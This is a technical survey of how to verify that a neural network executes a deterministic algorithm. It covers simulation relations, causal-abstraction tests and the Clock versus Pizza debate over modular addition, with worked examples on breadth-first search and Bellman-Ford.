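# Verifying That a Neural Network Has Learned to Execute a Deterministic Algorithm

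## Background: algorithms, networks that learn them, and kinds of guarantee

Neural algorithmic reasoning means training neural networks to internally carry out algorithmic procedures, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map. An optimisation routine adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its answers on example inputs are correct, without anyone programming the procedure into it. The network may also answer correctly on thousands of inputs that the routine never used. It might still sort only lists that resemble the examples, so verification means settling by proof whether it sorts every list.

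Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, explain the field's aim by contrasting classical algorithms, which have strong guarantees but accept only clean, abstract inputs, with neural networks, which can handle messy inputs but guarantee little. Their example is a 1955 study of railway traffic by Harris and Ross, who had to reduce each stretch of track to a single capacity figure before any flow algorithm could run, and admitted the figure rested largely on judgment. A network that imitates the algorithm on long vectors of numbers would not need to reduce each stretch to one figure. Veličković and Blundell acknowledge that even for sorting, a neural network is not guaranteed to work on lists of every length, or even on every list of one length.

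### Algorithms as rules for changing a state

A deterministic algorithm consists of a set of states, a start rule that turns the input into a first state, a transition rule that gives the next state from the current one, and a stopping rule. Dershowitz (2012), in *The Generic Model of Computation*, gives a similar definition, with a set of states, a subset of initial states and a partial transition function. A run ends when it reaches a state with no successor. Gurevich and Yavorskaya (2022), in *A more abstract bounded exploration postulate*, give every state a successor, so the stopping rule has to be specified separately. Because no state has more than one successor, the input determines the whole sequence of states, which is called the algorithm's trace on that input.

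The transition rule may use only the current state, so the state has to record any earlier event that matters. This restriction is relevant to neural networks because many of them carry additional numbers from one step to the next, and those numbers can hold information that the algorithm would not have stored.

Two graph algorithms serve as running examples. A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. Breadth-first search finds every node reachable from a chosen source by following edges. Its state is one bit per node. The start rule sets the source's bit to 1 and all others to 0. In each round, a node's bit becomes 1 if its own bit or any neighbour's bit was 1, and the search stops when a round changes nothing. The bit of a node three hops (edges) from the source becomes 1 in round three.

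The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest distances. Every edge now has a length w(u,v), and the state holds a distance estimate d(v) for each node, at first 0 for the source and infinity elsewhere. In each round every node applies the update

d(v) = min over neighbours u of d(u) + w(u,v),

where v counts as its own neighbour at length 0, so that an estimate never gets worse. Take four nodes s, a, b and c, with s as the source and edges s–a of length 4, s–b of length 1, a–b of length 2, a–c of length 1 and b–c of length 5. Both algorithms run as follows.

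| Round | Nodes reached (breadth-first search) | d(s) | d(a) | d(b) | d(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | s, a, b | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | s, a, b, c | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | no change, stop | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 (no change, stop) |

In round 2, node a's estimate falls from 4, the length of its direct edge, to 1 + 2 = 3, the length of the path through b. Node c's estimate in that round is 4 + 1 = 5 because it is computed from a's old estimate, and it falls to 3 + 1 = 4 in round 3. After k rounds, each estimate equals the length of the shortest path with at most k edges. When edge lengths are positive, a shortest path in a four-node graph has at most three edges, so three rounds are enough.

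An algorithm's name does not always determine its trace. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a textbook version of breadth-first search that keeps a queue and handles one node at a time. This version reaches the same nodes as the round-by-round version but passes through quite different states, so anyone verifying the steps has to specify the version.

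### Networks that learn a procedure

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers that chains simple operations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very small example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which multiplies the input by 2, adds 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The 2 and the 1 are the weights. Real networks have many more. The breadth-first-search network studied in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) has about 200,000. Training starts with random weights. At each step, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples, and an optimiser changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained each network for 12,000 steps.

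A graph neural network takes in a graph with a vector of numbers on each node, and often on each edge, and outputs a new vector for each node. For every edge, a message function combines the vectors at the two ends with the edge's own. Each node then merges its incoming messages by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum, and an update function combines the result with the node's old vector. Petar Veličković's essay *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, in The Gradient, matches these operations to Bellman-Ford: the node vector holds d(v), the message function computes d(u) + w(u,v), and the merging operation takes the smallest result. For this reason, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, had favored the maximum as the merging operation, since it selects the minimum when the values are negated. Because the same message and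 update functions apply at every node, one set of weights can run on a graph of any size, though not necessarily correctly.

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and, at each position, outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its attention layers mix information between positions in proportions that depend on what the positions contain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained very small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The network's answer is the number with the highest of the 64 scores at the last position.

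Much of the work on graph algorithms uses an encode-process-decode layout. In the version of Veličković and colleagues, an encoder turns each node's current value (a bit, a distance) and its previous hidden vector into a new vector. A processor, the graph neural network, then exchanges messages between nodes. A decoder reads each node's next value from the result, and a small termination network estimates whether the run should end. If it should not, the decoded values go back into the encoder and the same processor runs again, for at most as many steps as the graph has nodes. The encoder, decoder and termination network are plain linear maps, so the processor does nearly all the computing. Repeating the processor matters because larger graphs need more rounds of messages. A stack of ten separately trained layers performs only ten rounds, while a repeated processor can run for as long as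 the input requires. Like an algorithm's transition rule, the repeated processor also stays fixed from step to step.

"Without explicit programming" means that the network's weights come from optimisation on examples. People choose the layout, the loss and the examples (which may include the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints), but nobody writes the transition rule in code, so there is no source code to inspect. Eberle, Mcgee and colleagues (2025), in *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, found little research on which algorithms large language models have learned.

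*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language description into a short Python program that sets the weights of a small network, without data or training. One such network, built to compute the day of the week, gave the wrong day for every date because one constant was 4 instead of 5. Correcting the constant fixed the network. A trained network, by contrast, rarely has a single constant that can be corrected this way, because thousands of weights contribute to each answer and none has a documented role.

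### Why algorithmic tasks suit verification

Veličković and Blundell propose training a network to execute a known algorithm so that its processor can be reused on raw data. They would train the processor on clean synthetic inputs, freeze its weights, and then train a new encoder and decoder around it for data such as live traffic readings. This is their answer to the objection that one could simply run the algorithm. Veličković recalls in The Gradient a reviewer who was "just not sure that this research should even exist", and concedes that no network will execute the target algorithm better than the algorithm itself. For verification, having a target algorithm is an advantage because it supplies an exact standard of correctness.

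Albarghouthi gives the example of Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Such a proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the program computes a given mathematical function. Most uses of neural networks lack a specification that would make this possible. Nobody can state the mathematical function that maps pixels to "cat", for example, so researchers prove partial properties of image recognition networks instead. A typical one is robustness, for instance that slightly brightening a particular photograph leaves its label unchanged. Finding the right partial properties is hard, and Albarghouthi is among those who think it is harder than proving them.

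Sorting poses no such difficulty. Veličković and Blundell write its specification as a precondition, that the input is a finite list of integers, and a postcondition, that the output contains the same integers in ascending order. Both halves of the postcondition matter, since a network that always returned a row of zeros would satisfy the second. Albarghouthi's notation for a specification is

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

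and it carries a universal reading: for any x that makes the precondition true, the result r makes the postcondition true. One counterexample refutes it. For Bellman-Ford the precondition could be a finite graph with positive edge lengths and a marked source, and the postcondition that each node's output equals its shortest distance.

A specification may also prescribe the intermediate states, which a correct output does not confirm. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) point out that all correct sorting algorithms end in the same order, so a sorted output does not show which one ran.

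### From test scores to universal guarantees

The most common and weakest evidence is a test score, the share of correct answers on a sample of inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained on graphs of 20 nodes and tested on 35 new graphs at each of three sizes. With the maximum as the merging operation, the network's final answers for breadth-first search were 100% correct at 20 and 50 nodes and 99.80% at 100. With the mean, they were 100% correct at 20 nodes but 57.89% at 50 and 21.40% at 100. The two versions therefore had the same score at the training size, although only one stayed accurate on larger graphs. A larger sample could not have covered every possible graph either, because there are 2^190 ways to draw edges among 20 labelled nodes.

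Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi report a subtler case, in which six of their 23 training runs produced networks that reproduced every intermediate state on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. On those graphs, the networks marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. About 99% of the training graphs were at most five hops deep, so almost nothing in the training data would have penalised this fault.

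A bound on average accuracy is a proved statement, though about an average. Gross and colleagues prove inequalities of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the network, t an input drawn from a stated distribution, l the right answer, f the score (1 for a correct output, 0 for a wrong one) and b the bound. Sampling error no longer enters, but wrong answers remain possible. Their task has 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all, and doing so gives an average accuracy of 0.9992 across 151 trained networks. That figure is exact, and it amounts to some 13,000 wrong answers per network. A cheaper proof guarantees 0.9531 on average, which leaves room for nearly 800,000, and the number b by itself does not locate them.

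A universal guarantee covers every allowed input, often only up to a fixed size. For example, the breadth-first-search construction in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* stores node identifiers in l bits, so it handles at most 2^l − 1 nodes, or 1,023 with ten bits. Even with a fixed size, there can be many possible inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certify a network for the Luhn checksum, the test that catches mistyped card numbers, on all 10^16 strings of sixteen digits. Because many strings lead to the same internal sums, they only had to follow 145 distinct states. A universal guarantee can also allow a bounded error. Their income-tax network comes with a proof that it stays within $1.90 of the true tax for every income up to $2 million.

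Some guarantees hold for inputs of every size. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the proof needs an argument that carries over from one step to the next. Another network by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which finds shortest paths with integer edge lengths from 1 to 5, is an example. It stores a closeness c(v) for each node, which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 elsewhere. In each round, a node computes m, the maximum of c(u) − w(u,v) over its neighbours u, and should keep the larger of c(v) and m. Checking that the weights correctly compute the larger value requires testing a finite set of about 16.8 million pairs of integers. Once this check succeeds, the same induction over rounds that proves Bellman-Ford correct extends the result to every graph.

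The network is exact only for distances up to 4,096, because closeness cannot fall below 0. Along a path whose edges all have length 5, the first error comes at hop 820. The network also needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and at least n − 1 rounds for a graph with n nodes. Its weights were set directly rather than learned. Proving the same result for learned weights is harder, because training does not generally produce integers.

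All of these proofs depend on a sound method, meaning one that never certifies a false statement. For Gross and colleagues, the method is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number does not exceed the network's true average accuracy. Running C on a trained network therefore gives a valid lower bound on that network's accuracy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a C that always returned 0 would be sound. It is harder to get a bound close to the true accuracy with a tolerable amount of computation.

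A sound method can also fail to prove a true property. Albarghouthi's example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks contain and that linear formulas cannot express exactly. A verifier can instead enclose the curve in boxes, for instance by allowing any output between 0.73 and 1 whenever the input exceeds 1. A property that holds for everything in the boxes holds for the network. If the property fails somewhere in a box, the failure may be at a point off the curve, which the network never produces. A complete method reports only real counterexamples.

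### A working definition, and a complaint

By 2026 the field had grown so broad that its members disagreed about what belonged to it. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) offers a "minimal informal definition": a pipeline of neural modules that learns to carry out an algorithmic procedure with its own computation at run time, without calling an external algorithm. The design must also favour algorithm-like computation, for example through a suitable architecture or training on intermediate states. This excludes fixed algorithms embedded in networks and generic networks trained on algorithmic tasks without such a design. It probably also excludes the small transformers of Gross and colleagues and the written networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, although one would want to prove the same things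 about them.

The definition requires little proof. He and colleagues list agreement with a reference algorithm on a distribution of inputs and extrapolation to other sizes among the behaviour that counts as algorithmic, and both are normally established by testing. They complain that the field has "few guarantees regarding correctness, generalization, or failure modes", and they advise against replacing a classical algorithm with a learned one where the stakes are high and users need certificates.

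Others describe the same shortage. Nerem, Stoll and colleagues, in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, find that existing work is either largely empirical or concerned only with expressivity, meaning what some choice of weights could compute rather than what training finds. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges theoretical results for certain graph neural networks but says they apply only to particular architectures and families of algorithms. One exception is discrete neural algorithmic reasoning, a method that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova published in 2025, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues credit with proving its trained networks correct.

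## What it means for a network to execute a given algorithm

A proof that a network executes an algorithm may establish any of three claims. Output correctness means that the network gives the specified output on every allowed input. Step correctness means that the network's successive states correspond to those of the algorithm. Internal correspondence means that changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

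Suppose the task is to add three digits a, b and c, and the algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. A network that has memorised the answers to all 1,000 inputs has output correctness, but it never computes a + b. A network that computes b + c and then adds a also gives the right outputs, but it follows the steps of a different algorithm. Suppose we now add to the memorising network one neuron that computes a + b but whose output the rest of the network doesn't use. An observer can read s from this neuron at the step when the algorithm would hold it, so the states match step by step. The network then has step correctness but not internal correspondence, because overwriting the neuron leaves the answer unchanged, whereas overwriting s in the algorithm would change it.

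### Two ways to add on a circle

Researchers have argued most about these distinctions over modular addition, the task of computing a + b mod p, which is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. It is easy to check whether a network's outputs are correct, because p = 59 gives only 3,481 inputs and a researcher can test them all. It is harder to establish which algorithm produces those outputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out an algorithm from the weights of a small trained transformer. Later authors call it the Clock. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The network thus represents a by the pair (cos wa, sin wa). It then multiplies these coordinates to obtain the position of the sum:

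cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, each candidate answer c receives the score (or logit) cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c = a + b mod p.

With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The two formulas give (−0.81, 0.59), the coordinates of 2, at 144°. The scores for c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2, the remainder when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5.

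With p = 59 and a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. Networks therefore add up scores from several frequencies, since two numbers that are neighbours on one frequency's circle are usually far apart on another's. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies and confirmed their account by ablation, which means removing parts of the network and measuring how much its performance drops.

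Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another procedure in a transformer whose attention they had held constant. The Pizza, as they named it, starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. This requires an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily, and no multiplication of one input by the other. The score for candidate c becomes

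|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For p = 5, the pairs below all have the sum 2.

| Pair | Midpoint's angle | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock: score of 2, next best | Pizza: score of 2, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 72° | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.31 |
| 3, 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 1.00, 0.31 | 0.81, 0.25 |
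| 0, 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 1.00, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.10 |

The angles 72° and 252° are opposite ends of the same line through the centre. Both procedures answer correctly every time, but the Pizza's margin shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. On a circle of twelve numbers, the margin can vanish. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses the Pizza needs more circles to tell such pairs apart.

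Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell which procedure a network runs, comparing the constant-attention network with one that had ordinary attention, both for p = 59. The Pizza uses only the average of the two input embeddings, so a small change to either embedding should affect a score in the same way. The similarity of the two effects was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the other. Zhong and colleagues also measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends only on a − b and near 1 when a − b hardly matters. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the other.

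The most direct evidence came from reducing the embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, that network answered 32.8% of inputs correctly and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

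### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that these networks all follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if c is a non-negative integer below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, then c must be 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency respond to a set of candidates that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the overlap of these sets identifies the answer. They prove that about log p random frequencies suffice for a reasonable margin, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at that rate. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

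Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network and examined the values entering its first layer of neurons after attention. For one frequency, these values formed the filled disc of averaged points that the Pizza predicts, rather than the bare circle that the Clock predicts. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found nearly indistinguishable statistics for constant and ordinary attention. Their theorem assumes that each first-layer neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, which is a good approximation in wide networks but a poorer one in narrow networks.

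*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) provides evidence against Pizza. It reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run at p = 31, where Zhong and colleagues classify only values below 0.6 as Pizza. Adding Pizza terms to a Clock-like fit of the scores improved it by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores. However, Clock-like terms alone explain 81% of the variance of the artificial Pizza scores, so a good fit with such terms does not by itself show which procedure a network uses.

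Both findings can be true. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the first layer, while distance irrelevance depends only on the final scores. A network could begin with a disc and remove the dependence on a − b afterwards. Whether such a network "runs the Clock" depends on which intermediate states the name is meant to cover.

A similar dispute arose over networks trained on permutations, the reorderings of a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues from modular addition to permutations. McCracken and colleagues report that another team then trained networks under identical conditions but interpreted them as using a different algorithm, based on sorting the permutations into classes.

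### Step correctness as a simulation relation

A claim of step correctness has to specify what it means for a network state to match an algorithm state. Let T be the algorithm's transition rule and F one application of the processor. A simulation relation R is a set of matching pairs (h, s), where h is a network state and s an algorithm state, that meets three conditions:

1. For every allowed input, the network's first state matches the algorithm's first state.
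2. If h matches s and s has a successor, then F(h) matches T(s).
3. If h matches s and the algorithm stops at s, then the network stops at h with the same output.

Induction over the steps then shows that the two runs match from start to finish. If the algorithm is correct, the network's output is also correct. The definition can also let several network layers correspond to one algorithm step, as long as the claim specifies which layers.

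R often comes from a function τ that maps network states to algorithm states. The second condition then becomes τ(F(h)) = T(τ(h)), which means that running the network and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then running the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) imposes essentially this condition on each variable of an algorithm and calls a mapping that meets it consistent.

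The second condition must hold at every state the network can reach, and a test may not reveal that it fails at some of them. For example, a network for breadth-first search might store a number at each node and count the node as reached when the number exceeds 0.5. The source starts at 1 and all other nodes at 0. In each round, every node keeps the larger of its own number and 0.9 times the largest number among its neighbours, so a node k hops from the source ends up with 0.9^k. At six hops this is 0.53, which still counts as reached, but at seven it is 0.48 and the network misses the node. On graphs at most six hops deep, the network's state is correct in every round. The proof fails because the state with 0.53 matches the algorithm's state but its successor does not. The networks of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi that failed on deep, dense graphs had also passed a test of step correctness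 without having the property.

### Swapping values between two runs

Reading a value off a network cannot establish internal correspondence, as the idle neuron example showed. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) proposes a different kind of check and illustrates it with a network that does basic arithmetic. The paper contrasts this check with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a value from the network's activations. A probe can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the answer.

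The check, called an interchange intervention, needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose a network computes a + b + c, and someone claims that a certain group of its neurons holds a + b. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7).

We run the network on the source and record the group's activations. Then we run it on the base, replace the group's activations with the recorded ones, and compute the later layers from them. The same swap in the algorithm replaces s = 3 with s = 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds a + b and the later layers use it, the network also outputs 12. If the group holds b + c, the output is 1 + 12 = 13. The output is 16 if the group holds the whole sum, and it stays at 6 if no later layer uses the group.

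*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines causal abstraction by requiring this agreement for every pair of base and source. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so it is feasible to check them all. The pairs include those in which base and source are equal, so complete agreement also implies that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. In larger problems, researchers sample pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes as a graded measure, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As with any test score, even 100% accuracy on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the untested pairs.

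Several variables can share the same neurons. If one neuron holds s + c and another holds s − c, overwriting either neuron changes both s and c. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two coordinates, one proportional to s and the other to c, so a swap along the first changes only s. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and co-authors, uses gradient descent to find such a rotation. The rotation, or any function used in its place, is called an alignment map.

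*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. In the paper's hand-written network, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they encode whether the objects in the first pair are the same. In a trained network, an earlier study found no set of neurons that worked this way, but it found the comparisons after rotating the network's activation space.

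### The triviality objection

Allowing a rotation raises the question of why other mappings should not be allowed. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that under a loose enough definition, nearly every physical system implements every computation. For example, a rock that warms from 15 to 18 degrees passes through four whole-degree temperatures, which can be paired in order with the four successive states of Bellman-Ford in the earlier example. Under this mapping the rock has found the shortest distances, but whoever wrote the mapping had to run the algorithm first to get those states.

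David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match what the algorithm would have done under other conditions, and that each part of the algorithm's state must have its own physical counterpart. If the edge s–b had been longer, Bellman-Ford would have passed through different estimates, but the rock would have warmed in the same way. The rock also has no separate parts that stand for d(a) and d(b). Chalmers therefore describes a computation by states with several components, whose physical counterparts must have the right causal relations to each other.

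Interchange interventions meet both demands because they test changed values one variable at a time. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes trivial again if the alignment map may be any one-to-one function, because any algorithm for the task then passes every interchange intervention on the network under some map. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer, and that every output is reachable from some state of every layer. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order and solves the task.

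If a network's hidden state differs for every input, it identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, it can send the result to some hidden state that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the network is claimed to perform.

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. They also tested four sizes of Pythia language model on a task in which the model must work out who receives something in a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to". Only the two larger sizes ever learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

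With these maps, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that simply copies the first object into a variable, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a more powerful map would have succeeded. Accuracy was also low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map.

### Many explanations of one network

A related problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. To study it, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The formulas "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both compute XOR, but they produce different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR at the depth they considered.

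Because the network was small, they could enumerate explanations instead of searching for a good one. Starting from the network, they listed every sub-network and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each allowed an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting from the algorithm, they took only two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

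Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

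These results are less of a problem for verifying a given algorithm than for discovering an unknown one. A proof that a network's states match those of a given algorithm under a stated mapping remains valid even if another algorithm matches under a different mapping. However, the proof does not show that the network runs only the given algorithm.

### Limits on the mapping

The usual reply to the triviality objection is to allow only simple maps, mainly rotations and other linear maps. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use a value that is available as one. The Pythia experiments give this some support. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their alignment roughly followed the model's performance on the task, whereas the most flexible maps succeeded at every stage of training. Sutter and colleagues find this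 suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps.

A strict linear rule would also miss real implementations. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly non-linear way. Even a simple algorithm can look complicated in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained on multiplication mod p, where earlier studies had found a confusing mixture of nearly all frequencies because they used coordinates suited to addition. Writing each number as a power of a fixed base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. With p = 7 and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In these coordinates, the networks' computation became a form of the Clock.

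*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false positives. In a language model, one direction of the hidden state might control whether the next verb is singular or plural, while a neuron with no outgoing connections records the subject's gender. A linear map can combine the two directions into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb from "is" to "are". The model appears to choose verbs by gender, but gender affects the verb only because the swap carries information from the unconnected neuron to the direction that controls the verb.

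In a realistic case, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that solves over 99% of two-digit additions, holds a "carry the one" variable. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable with rotations alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. When they deleted those two coordinates, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. Deleting two random coordinates instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%.

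Deleting a component is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that backup components take over when researchers disable the main ones, so a model may use a component even if it still works without it.

Geiger and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept a minimal notion of implementation, under which the triviality result is true, and treat the missing requirement as a condition on explanation. They compare two circuits for the task with two pairs. One checks whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the results. The other checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The second circuit has no component for the second pair, but its first check and final answer together determine whether that pair is equal, so a one-to-one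 relabelling of values turns one circuit into the other. In the minimal sense, both circuits therefore implement the same algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, which a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a promising candidate that Feucht and colleagues found in the same Llama model in 2026. The model uses the same group of 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. An account of those neurons supports predictions about untested kinds of addition, as long as the model uses the same neurons for them.

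The safest way to verify a network is to fix the mapping from its state to the algorithm's state before the proof begins and include that mapping in the claim. The encode-process-decode layout helps because its linear decoder is already part of the network, and the decoded values become input to the next step. A verifier who reads the algorithm's state through that decoder has little freedom to choose a mapping that supplies the answer itself. The verifier must still account for the hidden vector that accompanies the decoded values.

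### The same algorithm, and the claim each purpose requires

All of this assumes that "the algorithm" is a definite thing. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no single equivalence relation between programs captures when they express the same algorithm. Breadth-first search shows the difficulty, since people use that name for both the queue-based and round-by-round versions.

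Narrower definitions work for particular purposes. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states and initial states and behave alike in all possible situations. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) identifies an algorithm with a set of execution traces, so two differently written programs for the identity function on true and false express the same algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms by a strict standard of this kind, since one computes the angle of the sum where the other computes a midpoint, but they are the same algorithm by the looser standard of McCracken and colleagues. As with breadth-first search, a verifier has to specify the version.

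How much to prove depends on what the network is for. A program that calls a network to sort lists needs only output correctness on every list it may send. If the lists or graphs have no fixed maximum size, a proof by induction over the algorithm's steps usually requires step correctness too. Users who read intermediate results, such as the distance estimates after three rounds of Bellman-Ford, also need step correctness.

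If a trained processor is frozen and attached to a new encoder, as Veličković and Blundell propose, the simulation relation must also cover hidden states that never occurred in training, because the new encoder may produce them. Someone who wants to edit a network's internal values, for instance to correct a wrong distance halfway through a run, needs internal correspondence to know what the edit will do.

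A readable program extracted from a network must at least give the same output as the network on every allowed input. If the program is meant to show how the network works, its steps must match the network's too. The accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues do not require an explanation of the network to be true. An explanation such as the Pizza algorithm can guide the proof towards a calculation that needs less computation, and a mistaken explanation weakens the bound on accuracy but does not make it false.

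## Training on an algorithm's steps, and what test scores show

Training data for a known algorithm is cheap, because the algorithm supplies the right answers. A researcher generates random inputs, runs the algorithm on each one, and records the trace as well as the output. The network then runs for as many steps as the trace has, and after each step a decoder reads a predicted state from it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos write the usual loss as

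L = L_output + Σ_t L_hint(t),

where L_output measures the error in the final answer and L_hint(t) the error in the predicted state at step t. The recorded states are the hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, use squared error for numerical hints such as distances. For the rest, such as whether a search has reached a node, they use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right label a low probability.

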